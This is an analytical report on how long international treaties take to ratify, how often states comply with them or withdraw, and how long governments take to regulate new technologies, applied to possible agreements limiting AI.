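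The convention requires its parties to ensure that public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party can apply the same rules to private companies or address the risks from companies by other means. The convention excludes national defence and most research and development, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. The convention should therefore be easier to ratify than a treaty that limits the most advanced AI systems.

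The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It needs only five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024). By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories but only one ratification (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU provided that ratification on 15 May 2026, two months after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101.

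The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needs four ratifications, including three from member states. Because no EU country has signed separately, those three will most likely come from the 15 non-EU member states that have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland.

The convention takes effect on the first day of the month that follows three full months after the fifth ratification. Even if four more parties ratified in December 2026, it would not be in force until 1 April 2027. To be in force by the end of 2030, it must reach its ratification threshold by 31 August of that year.

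Ratification has been slow so far. By late October 2026, the 21 signatories had together accumulated about 34 years since signing, with one ratification, a rate of 0.03 per signatory per year. At that rate, the remaining 20 would take about seven years to produce four more. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it rests on a single ratification and few governments ratify in the first year or two after signing. Two older Council of Europe conventions that also needed five ratifications took effect sooner. The cybercrime convention took about two and a half years from opening for signature to entry into force, and the data protection convention took more than four.

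### Adding negotiation and ratification times

Adding the median negotiation time to the median ratification time usually underestimates the whole wait, because a long delay in either stage is enough to make the whole process long. Suppose negotiations are equally likely to take 2, 3 or 7 years, and ratification 1, 2 or 6 (the figures are invented). The medians are 3 and 2, which add up to 5. But the nine equally likely totals are 3, 4, 4, 5, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 13 years, and their median is 8. Adding the averages does give the correct average total, which here is 4 plus 3, or 7 years.

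With real figures, too, adding the medians of the two stages gives too short a total. The median for the many-party talks was 74 months, or 6.2 years. If ratification happens at a constant rate, Korula's average of 4.2 years implies a median of 2.9, so the two medians add up to about 9 years. But if both stages have constant rates and are independent, the median total is 10.6 years, and the chance of finishing within 9 years is only 42%. On these assumptions, the chance of an agreed text within four years is 36%, but the chance of a treaty in force by then is 14%. Even 14% is too high, because a constant rate allows some treaties to pass through both stages within months.

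The stages may not be independent either. If the subjects that are hardest to negotiate are also the slowest to ratify, the median total moves closer to the sum of the medians, but very long waits become more common. Measuring each treaty's total time from start to finish avoids these problems. The High Seas Treaty took 97 months from the start of formal negotiations to entry into force, while the test-ban treaty has still not entered into force almost 33 years after its talks began.

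## How often do states keep to their agreements?

Once a treaty is in force, states usually do what it requires, but many treaties mostly require what their members would have done anyway. The best measurements of how often states keep burdensome promises come from military alliances. Estimates of how often allies have honoured their commitments in war range from 14% to about 75%, depending on the period and the method of counting.

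Compliance means doing what an agreement requires, while effectiveness is the change in outcomes that the agreement caused. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of intercontinental missile launchers. The United States was not building new ones, so it could comply with that limit by carrying on as before. Conversely, a country that promises to halve its emissions but cuts them by 40% has broken its promise, even if the treaty caused the whole cut.

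### Promises between allies

Alliances are easier to score than most treaties, because the promise applies when a war breaks out and historians usually know who fought, but estimates still vary widely. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) reports that two studies from the 1980s found that allies honoured 27% and 23% of their commitments. Both studies measured whether states had joined their allies' wars, regardless of what the treaty had promised.

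In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) examined what alliance treaties specifically required. Many alliances covered only certain enemies or regions, and some promised only neutrality. For instance, the US commitment under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization applied only to communist aggression, so India's war with Pakistan in 1971 did not trigger it. When they compared what states did with what they had promised, the rate at which states kept their commitments rose to 74.5% for 1816 to 1944.

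Berkemeier and Fuhrmann later extended the period to 2003, and the rate fell to 50%, or 41% for defence pacts alone. Storm gives the number of tests in each period, where a test is a case in which a war triggered a defence commitment. Storm also cites a rate of 13.95%, which matches 6 of the 43 tests since 1945. The remaining figures follow by arithmetic.

| Period | Tests of defence pacts | Honoured | Rate |
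|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1944 | 59 | 36 | 61% |
| 1945–2003 | 43 | 6 | 14% |
| Whole period | 102 | 42 | 41% |

Most of the gap between the two estimates therefore comes from the years after 1945. Some of it probably comes from differences in the kinds of promises counted, since the 74.5% estimate includes pacts that a state can keep just by not fighting.

Storm argues that the figure for recent decades is too low. Only 19% of the defence alliances active after 1945 faced a war that counted as a test, compared with 53% before. If attackers avoid strong alliances, the ones that get tested are the weaker ones. The coding is also strict, because an ally must contribute at least 1,000 troops or suffer 100 battle deaths. Providing weapons or bases, or sending warships as a warning, does not count. In the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, the United States had promised to defend both countries,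 so it could not have fought for one without breaking its promise to the other.

*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) found that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that wars triggered over two centuries, which is the newest estimate and lies between the earlier ones. It too found lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases account for the low rate in that group.

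### Do treaties change what states do?

The broadest attempt to measure the effectiveness of treaties is a 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. The team searched about 24,000 records, according to one member's Nautilus article, *Do International Treaties Work?*, and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact. Of these, 82 reported enough detail for their results to be pooled in a meta-analysis, which covered 53 treaties. The researchers had set out their main comparisons beforehand in a published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which left them less room to choose comparisons that gave striking results.

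An effect could be a change in any outcome that a study had linked to a treaty, from trade flows to child labour. To put such different outcomes on one scale, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic:

z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The z-score measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how large the effect is. A study with four times as many observations will typically give twice the z-score for the same effect. The review is therefore better evidence on whether treaties have detectable effects than on how large those effects are.

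Poirier and Hoffman's review, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, found that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. It found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Among these treaties, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design feature associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement.

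Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also tended to do better. Studies found larger effects when they measured from signature than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves may change behaviour. Another possible explanation is that governments sign when they have already decided to change policy.

That second possibility is a problem for most of the studies in the review, because states choose which treaties to join. A treaty looks more effective than it is if the states most willing to comply join first, and a human rights treaty can look harmful if repressive governments join it to win approval. The review linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, but nearly every country has joined that convention, so there are few non-members to compare with.

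Researchers disagree about how much can be learned despite this. Von Stein (2005) argued that the apparent effect of treaty membership in Simmons's earlier work was largely due to which states had joined. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select willing states and constrain them, so proof of selection does not rule out constraint.

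*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, argues that statistics cannot show whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, because states that wanted the bomb and states that never did both joined, and nobody can observe the same states in a world without the treaty. Another CSIS article, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, relies on other evidence and concludes that the treaty probably did slow the spread, partly because inspections made weapons programmes harder to hide. The lack of a measurable benefit from security treaties is therefore only weak evidence that they do nothing.

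### Easy agreements and hard ones

In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that states generally comply with treaties and that fear of punishment has little to do with it. In their account, most breaches come from vague wording, governments that lack the means to comply, or social and economic changes beyond their control. They recommended better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing.

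Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is usually high but argue that the treaties that exist are mostly easy to keep, because governments seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break. They compare judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that drops most of its rehearsals can still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music.

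They define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their model, two countries each start with a 100% tariff and agree to equal cuts. As the cuts grow, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the deal, so a deeper treaty needs a longer punishment to deter cheating. Two periods of renewed high tariffs are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot deter it on a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but the pattern will appear wherever temptation grows faster than benefit.

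Several well-known treaties fit the argument. SALT II, the 1979 agreement that never reached a Senate vote, would have allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%. Most of the early cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required them. In trade, deeper commitments came with stronger enforcement. GATT members authorised retaliation only once, while the WTO authorises it unless every member objects.

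A group of arms treaties from the end of the Cold War is the main difficulty for Downs and colleagues. One of them, START, cut strategic warheads by about 40% with no formal means of punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so nobody can tell how many weapons the Soviet Union would have kept without a treaty. This explanation fits the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles less well, because the two governments signed it four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

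Chayes and Chayes had already given reasons to doubt that punishment is the solution to noncompliance. Retaliation can set off a long series of reprisals that does more damage than the original breach. A violation that others are likely to discover also benefits the violator less, which can deter it even without sanctions. This second argument is most convincing for cheating that benefits a state only while it stays secret. Discovery alone is less likely to deter a state that would gain from building a weapon even after its rivals found out.

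The review by Hoffman and colleagues gives some support to both sides. Enforcement was associated with better results in most fields, as Downs and colleagues would expect, while trade and finance treaties did well without it. But a country can usually raise its own tariffs against a partner that cheats, so trade agreements may carry an informal threat of punishment even when the text doesn't include one.

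### Violations that stay hidden

Compliance records include only the violations that someone has found. In a hypothetical treaty where 30% of members cheat and the others detect a third of the cheats, the record will show 90% compliance when the true rate is 70%.

Many arms control agreements give states little chance to find out whether others are complying. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can check what states report. At the two middle levels, states report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40% of the agreements, the largest group, had no oversight.

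Governments concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two was New START, which expired in February 2026. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Part of the drop may simply be because governments negotiated fewer arms agreements of any kind.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is an extreme example of a state hiding a treaty violation. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and was one of its three depositaries, but it secretly expanded its programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it, many of them at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian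 producer of medicines.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention but could not prove one. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain and described the programme, and in 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged it. The convention had then been in effect for seventeen years, and for most of that time a researcher who counted only proven violations would have recorded the Soviet Union as compliant. Governments later tried to add an inspection protocol to the convention, but the talks failed in 2001.

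Detecting violations is of limited use if nobody responds to them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and Japan broke it repeatedly. One cruiser, the *Atago*, was 20% larger than Japan had announced. According to a historian whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States missed most of these violations, and domestic politics limited its response to those it knew about or suspected. This may help explain why the 2022 review found a benefit from enforcement but none from oversight or transparency.

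### A starting rate for rivals

No one seems to have measured how often rival powers comply with treaties that demand difficult restraint. The high compliance rates for treaties in general are a poor substitute, because so many of those treaties are easy to keep. Defence pacts are a closer comparison, because keeping one can mean going to war. Compliance was 41% for defence pacts since 1816 and two-thirds for alliances in the newest estimate, which suggests that states keep difficult promises roughly 40–65% of the time.

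A treaty between two rivals works only if both comply. If each has a 40–65% chance of complying and they decide independently, the chance that both comply is 16–42%. In practice, each side watches the other and is more likely to comply if its rival does, which raises the chance that both comply towards 40–65%. A reasonable starting range is therefore 30–50% that both sides keep to the limits once these become burdensome.

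An estimate near the top of the range would be reasonable for an agreement with inspections and a credible response to violations, and one near the bottom or below it if violations are easy to conceal. Military AI probably belongs in the second group. Wan and colleagues compare autonomous weapons with biological ones because developers can build autonomous weapons on civilian hardware and adapt a model made for logistics or surveillance to choose targets. The range is also for a single test, such as the outbreak of a war, while both sides could be tempted to break a limit on AI development every year it was in force.

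## How long do agreements last, and how often do states leave them?

In a typical year, states give up about one in 500 of their memberships in multilateral treaties. Two-party security treaties are much less durable. Since 1972 Washington and Moscow have brought six major nuclear arms treaties into force, and none is still in force.

### How agreements end

Some agreements have an expiry date. A party can also withdraw, which ends a two-party treaty but usually leaves a larger one in force for everyone else. The parties can dissolve an agreement together or replace it with a new one. An agreement can also fall into disuse if the parties stop applying it without formally ending it.

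The best counts of these endings come from international organisations, which have headquarters and hold meetings, so researchers can tell when they stop. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, found that 218 of the 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005 had ceased to exist by 2015. Members replaced 61 of them with a successor, dissolved 58 and merged 40 into other bodies. Another 48 ended through inactivity, and only four expired.

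The 218 organisations that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted as dead had lasted 23 years on average, excluding the 343 still running. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) counted 136 deaths among 532 organisations, or 0.7% per organisation-year. They did not count an organisation as dead if it continued through a merger or a successor. Using Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 218 deaths instead raises the rate to roughly 1.1%, at which half of all organisations would last more than 60 years. But the rate varies widely. About 19% of existing organisations ended in the 1910s, and security organisations have died more often than other kinds.

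### Rules for leaving

Most treaties with a withdrawal clause let a state leave after a notice period without giving reasons (Helfer 2005, *Exiting Treaties*). Some forbid withdrawal for the first few years or allow it only at fixed intervals. If a treaty has no such clause, international law generally bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it. States have sometimes left anyway. Indonesia quit the United Nations in 1965 but soon returned, and both sides then treated its absence as a pause in participation.

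Clauses that let states leave easily make joining less risky, so more states join and they may accept deeper commitments. But easy exit also gives each member less reason to invest in an agreement that its partners could soon abandon.

Arms control treaties are unusual in requiring a state to explain its withdrawal. The standard clause lets a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Each state decides for itself whether this has happened, so the clause is a weak barrier to withdrawal. Notice periods range from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to twelve in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

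A notice period also gives a government time to change its mind. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and cancelled its withdrawal before the notice period ended. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) estimate that governments carry out about 10% of their threats to leave an organisation. About half of the states that do leave return later.

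### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. That is 4.8%, but this share mixes memberships that had lasted for decades with others that had just begun. Forecasters can get an annual rate from Helfer's figures for five-year periods. In ten of the twelve periods, withdrawals were between 0.5% and 1.3% of all ratifications up to that point, or about 0.1–0.3% a year.

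| Event | Count | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| A state leaves a multilateral treaty | 1,547 | 0.2% per membership |
| A treaty loses a member for the first time | 191 of 5,416 treaties | 0.1% per treaty |
| A state leaves an international organisation | 387 | 0.1% per membership |
| An organisation has at least one withdrawal | 252 organisation-years | 1.4% per organisation |
| An organisation dies | 136 of 532 organisations | 0.7% per organisation |

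The rate for a treaty's first loss assumes that the treaties were about 30 years old on average. The rate for leaving an organisation assumes an average of 25 members.

A low rate for each member can still add up to a high chance that somebody leaves. At 0.2% a year, a given member of a 100-member treaty has a 2% chance of leaving within ten years. If members decide independently, the chance that at least one of them leaves is

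1 − (1 − 0.002)^(100 × 10) = 86%

In practice the chance is lower, because withdrawals cluster. Helfer's treaties had about six ratifications each. If states had decided independently, roughly 30% of such treaties would have lost a member within 30 years, but only 3.5% ever had. Helfer infers that a few treaties turn out badly for many of their members, who then leave in a group. Some of the 1,547 withdrawals were also routine, such as when a state left an old labour convention as it joined the replacement.

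States have been especially unlikely to leave large security and environmental treaties. No state has left the Biological Weapons Convention in over fifty years, though an annual withdrawal rate of 0.2% per member would imply about 14 departures. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members do not accept that it has left.

One departure does not usually destroy an organisation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that withdrawals in general had no clear effect on an organisation's survival, but a founding member's withdrawal multiplied the organisation's risk of ending at any given time by about five, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 20.

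### Does the old rate still hold?

Two recent events make the historical rate of withdrawal look too low. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines, which no state had left before. Under the convention, a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the fighting ends, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention instead.

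The convention has had five withdrawals in about 4,000 membership-years, a rate of 0.1% a year, which is no higher than usual. But no state left for 26 years, and then five of the eight members with a land border with Russia left within months of one another. A forecaster who applied the average rate to Finland in early 2025 would have ignored the most important fact, Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

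In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from 66 international bodies. Only six of them are formal organisations with member states, a founding treaty and a secretariat, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain in Good Authority. But the United States had previously left only 18 such organisations, and never more than two in a year. If all six withdrawals take effect, it will give up almost 7% of its roughly 90 memberships at once. It has also left the World Health Organization, and its departure from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, takes effect on 31 December 2026. That will be its third exit from UNESCO, after returns in 2003 and 2023.

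Broader definitions of withdrawal give a much higher count for the United States. The *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 cases since 1945 in which the country withdrew support from an international agreement or organisation, or about two a year.

Across all countries, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no rising trend in withdrawals from organisations, even with their data extended to 2026. They find that states are more likely to leave when their preferences have diverged from those of other members or their relative power is declining. The old rate is therefore still a fair starting point for most countries, but too low for the current US government and for states whose security has suddenly worsened.

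### The treaties between Washington and Moscow

These figures exclude two-party treaties. According to Helfer, states denounce those much more often. The closest precedents for an agreement between the United States and China are the treaties that limited American and Soviet (later Russian) missiles, warheads and missile defences.

| Treaty | Took effect | Ended | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
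| SALT I interim agreement | October 1972 | October 1977 | 5.0 | Expired |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | October 1972 | June 2002 | 29.7 | US withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | June 1988 | August 2019 | 31.2 | US withdrew |
| START I | December 1994 | December 2009 | 15.0 | Expired |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) | June 2003 | February 2011 | 7.7 | New START replaced it |
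| New START | February 2011 | February 2026 | 15.0 | Expired |

The governments also signed SALT II and, in 1993, START II, but neither took effect.

How long each treaty lasted depended heavily on its text. The ABM and INF treaties had no time limit, and both ended after about thirty years when the United States withdrew. It left the ABM Treaty to build missile defences and the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. The other four had fixed terms, and neither side formally withdrew from any of them. SORT ended 22 months early because a stricter treaty replaced it.

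An agreement's formal dates can understate or overstate how long states observe it. According to Global Zero's *From SALT to START*, both governments said shortly before SALT I expired that they would keep to it while they negotiated a successor. New START was weaker in its last years than its dates suggest. The parties extended it for five years on 3 February 2021, two days before it was due to expire, but Russia suspended its participation in February 2023.

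In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's main limits for another year without verification. President Trump called this a good idea but apparently never replied formally, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Twelve days after the treaty expired, a senior State Department official said he knew of no informal agreement to keep the limits, RFE/RL reported. In November 2026 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Sputnik, *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启*, 2026).

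### Exit from an AI agreement

A treaty that limits AI would need rules for when its limits should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement between NATO members and China to cap the computing power that developers may use to train a model. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveys defines a point at which its purpose is complete and the whole treaty ends. They mostly provide for a state that wants to leave early.

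Finke rates seven possible exit conditions by how accurately they track the real risk, how easily the parties could verify them, how much national sovereignty they preserve, and how well similar conditions have worked before.

| Condition for relaxing or ending the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
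| Withdrawal in exceptional circumstances | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A shared international project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties agree later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed time limit has the best precedent but tracks the risk poorly. Progress in preparedness tracks the risk best but has little precedent, so Finke combines several conditions. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

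Finke considers START I perhaps the closest parallel, because two rivals limited their own capabilities under detailed technical rules. START I had a 15-year term, an option to extend it by five years, and a supreme-interests clause that allowed withdrawal with six months' notice. Finke's proposal has the same three elements on a shorter timescale, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so a party that gave notice when it saw an outsider start building could leave the cap by the time the outsider finished.

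If no outside country could catch up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is a doubtful precedent because it allowed any party to end it with two years' notice, and Japan did so in December 1934.

### A survival estimate

The six treaties between Washington and Moscow give a rough survival curve for two-party security agreements, measured from entry into force. A treaty that ended exactly on an anniversary counts as ended at that anniversary. The constant-rate column uses a rate of 5.8% a year, from six endings in 103.6 treaty-years.

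| Years in force | Treaties surviving | Share | 95% interval | Constant-rate estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 of 6 | 83% | 36–100% | 75% |
| 10 | 4 of 6 | 67% | 22–96% | 56% |
| 15 | 2 of 6 | 33% | 4–78% | 42% |

Reasonable starting figures for a treaty's chance of survival are 80% at five years, 60% at ten and 40% at fifteen. The sample is tiny, and even these wide intervals are too narrow, because they treat the six treaties as independent when all of them involved the same two rivals. The figures should be lower for a treaty that is signed but not yet in force, since two of the eight that Washington and Moscow signed never took effect.

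The estimate should then be adjusted for the treaty's term. The probability of lasting fifteen years should be higher for an agreement with no time limit, since the ABM and INF treaties, which had none, both lasted about thirty years. An agreement with a five-year term would end after five years unless the parties decided to continue it. The two governments formally extended only one of the three treaties that reached the end of their original terms, New START.

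## How long after a technology arrives do binding rules follow?

Regulatory lag is the time between a technology's arrival and the first binding rule aimed at it. It has ranged from a few months to several decades, but much of that variation depends on which two dates a researcher picks. For aeroplanes, reasonable choices put the first binding rule anywhere from three years before the technology's arrival to 55 years after it.

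### Choosing the dates

The usual figure for aviation is 23 years, from the Wright brothers' first powered flight in December 1903 to the US Air Commerce Act of May 1926. Industry leaders had sought the law because they believed the public would not trust air travel without federal safety standards.

Either the start or the end date of this lag could reasonably be different. Passengers could not buy tickets in 1903, and counting from the first scheduled aeroplane passenger service, which began in Florida in January 1914, cuts the American lag to 12 years. By then Britain already had an Aerial Navigation Act, which from 1911 let the government ban flights over chosen areas. For international rules, the end date might be the Chicago Convention of 1944, which *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) says set unified rules for air travel between countries. For specialised regulators, the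 choice could be either of two American agencies.

| Rule or regulator | Years after first flight (1903) | Years after first scheduled service (1914) |
|---|---|---|
| 1911: British Aerial Navigation Act | 8 | −3 |
| 1926: US Air Commerce Act | 23 | 12 |
| 1938: US Civil Aeronautics Authority | 35 | 24 |
| 1944: Chicago Convention | 41 | 30 |
| 1958: US Federal Aviation Agency | 55 | 44 |

The British date is the right one for forecasting when any government will pass a binding rule, and 1926 is the right one for forecasting when Congress will. Comparing the first rule for one technology with the creation of a dedicated agency for another is misleading, because most of the difference will come from the definitions.

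### Eight technologies

The next table gives two end dates for each technology: an early binding rule, and a broader rule or regulator that came later.

| Technology | Arrival | Early binding rule | Years | Broader rule or regulator | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones | 1876: Bell's patent | 1910: US federal control of rates | 34 | 1934: Federal Communications Commission | 58 |
| Cars | 1886: Benz's patent | 1901: Connecticut speed limits | 15 | 1966: US federal safety law | 80 |
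| Aeroplanes | 1903: first powered flight | 1911: British Aerial Navigation Act | 8 | 1926: US Air Commerce Act | 23 |
| Nuclear power | 1942: first reactor | 1946: US Atomic Energy Act | 4 | 1975: Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 33 |
| Computer hacking | 1971: sale of "blue boxes" | 1978: Florida computer crime law | 7 | 1986: US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | 15 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1972: first spliced molecules | 1976: US rules for funded research | 4 | 1990: European directives | 18 |
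| High-frequency trading | 1998: became possible | 2013: German law | 15 | 2018: EU-wide rules apply | 20 |
| Consumer drones | 2010: first popular model | 2015: US registration rule | 5 | 2016: US rules for commercial flights | 6 |

The median lag is 7.5 years to the early rule and 21.5 years to the broader one. Both figures cover the same technologies and starting dates, so the choice of end date alone almost triples the median.

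Some of the starting dates are also debatable. Computer hacking would start later under a stricter definition that excluded blue boxes, devices that tricked the telephone network into giving free calls. The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened in 1957, so counting from commercial use would put the Atomic Energy Act 11 years before the starting date.

The early rules also differ in reach. Connecticut's speed limits applied only within the state. The 1976 rules on recombinant DNA, which governed the splicing of genes from different organisms, bound only researchers with federal funding. Some of them had already voluntarily paused the riskiest experiments.

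All eight technologies eventually got a binding rule. Because the sample leaves out technologies that never got one, the median times are too short as estimates for a technology that has no rules yet.

### What the historical evidence contains

Researchers have seldom tried to measure these lags. One informal set of notes from June 2013 reports finding very little data. It distinguishes regulatory lag from regulatory delay, the time a usable technology waits for permission. The nearest thing to a statistic came from Ippolito's 1979 study of car insurance, in which price changes took 11 months in unregulated US states and 21 months in regulated ones. That difference shows how much an existing regulator slows companies down, but it is poor evidence of how long governments take to write rules for something new.

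The rest of the notes cover individual cases, including hacking and high-frequency trading (computers buying and selling within fractions of a second). The author concluded that governments usually take years to respond, roughly as long as a political cycle. One implication was that an AI takeoff lasting five years or more could happen without any meaningful political control. But the author picked the cases without a list of technologies to sample from and used loose starting dates, so the conclusion is better read as a hypothesis than as a base rate.

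The trading case also shows that one technology can have both a short lag and a long one. After a sudden crash in share prices in May 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission took about five weeks to order trading halts for stocks that move too sharply, because it could use powers it already had. New legislation took much longer. The notes contain a prediction that significant regulation of high-frequency trading was still years away. Less than a year later, in May 2014, the EU adopted rules on algorithmic trading, but it did not apply them until January 2018. Whether the prediction was right depends on whether the lag is measured to the rules' adoption or to their application.

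People who discussed the notes disagreed about starting dates too. One estimated a lag of 17–23 years for aviation, using British, Soviet and American laws from the 1920s but overlooking the British law of 1911. The same person doubted that rules for consumer drones would take twenty years. Another replied that the lag for drones should be measured from their first major military use. By that measure, the American registration rule of 2015 took about twenty years, since the US military began flying Predator drones in the mid-1990s.

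### Invention or widespread use?

Kolacz and Quintavalla (2018) argue in *The Conduit between Technological Change and Regulation* that governments make new law once enough people use an invention that it causes a problem existing law cannot handle, rather than in response to the invention alone. This is a reason to measure the delay from a date later than the invention.

One of Kolacz and Quintavalla's cases is the Dutch windmill. From the fifteenth century, windmills drained farmland by lifting water into shared storage basins. As more windmills were built, they lifted so much water into the basins that nearby farms were at risk of flooding. Regional water authorities began to require permits, and in 1562 the authority in Delfland fixed the water level. Kolacz and Quintavalla describe a similar order of events for modern wind turbines, which the Netherlands promoted on a large scale in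 the 1970s and began to regulate a few years later. Poland defined virtual currency in law in 2018, about nine years after cryptocurrencies began to spread.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence is a weak test of it. Kolacz and Quintavalla deliberately exclude laws that governments pass early out of fear, so their cases could hardly show law arriving before widespread use, as the Atomic Energy Act and the British aviation law did. Kolacz and Quintavalla also acknowledge that legislators were trying to regulate self-driving cars while these were still rare. Even the windmill case has an earlier rule. In 1444 Delfland ordered drainage windmills to run whenever there was enough wind, which made the flooding worse.

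Their idea is still useful for splitting a lag into the time a technology takes to spread and the time governments then take to respond. If the first scheduled service roughly marks the spread of American aviation, the 23-year lag divides into 11 years of spread and 12 years of government response. A technology that spreads quickly will have a shorter total lag even if governments work no faster than before.

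### Six AI milestones

A 2026 study applied a more explicit method to AI. It took six milestones in language models, self-driving cars and protein prediction, and looked for the official response to each in China, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom. For each pair it recorded three dates:

- T0: developers announce the capability
- T1: the government first recognises it in an official document
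- T2: the first binding rule takes effect

The recognition lag is T1 − T0, the response lag is T2 − T1, and the total lag is their sum.

For ChatGPT in the EU, T0 is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released it. T1 is 21 April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and T2 is 2 August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. The recognition lag is −19 months, the response lag 51 months and the total 32 months. A negative recognition lag means the official document came before the capability. In this case it overstates the Commission's foresight, because the 2021 proposal had no provisions for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those after ChatGPT became popular.

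Observation ended on 31 December 2025, and the study treated milestones with no binding rule by then as right-censored.

| Jurisdiction | Median total lag |
|---|---|
| China | 10.2 months, or 31 months in a second analysis |
| European Union | 32–62 months, or at least 62 months in a second analysis |
| United States | Not reached |
| United Kingdom | Not reached |

"Not reached" means that fewer than half of the milestones had a binding rule by the end of 2025, though some may have had one. The United States, for example, had one for self-driving cars after 24 months, compared with nine and a half months in China. Some US states have also passed AI laws. No jurisdiction had a binding rule for AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

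The two medians for China differ by a factor of three. The longer one comes from the study's "collapsed" analysis, which probably merges related milestones. The dates fit that reading. OpenAI published GPT-3, an early large language model, in May 2020, and China's rules on synthetic media took effect 31 months later, in January 2023. If GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 count as one milestone that began with GPT-3, China's lag is 9.5 months for self-driving cars and 31 months for language models, and it has no end date for protein prediction. The median of the three is 31 months. Counting each language model separately adds two short lags, 8.5 months for ChatGPT and 5.0 for GPT-4, which lowers the median.

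The longer figure is safer for forecasts about a new kind of capability, because the shorter one measures how soon a new model came under rules that were often already in progress.

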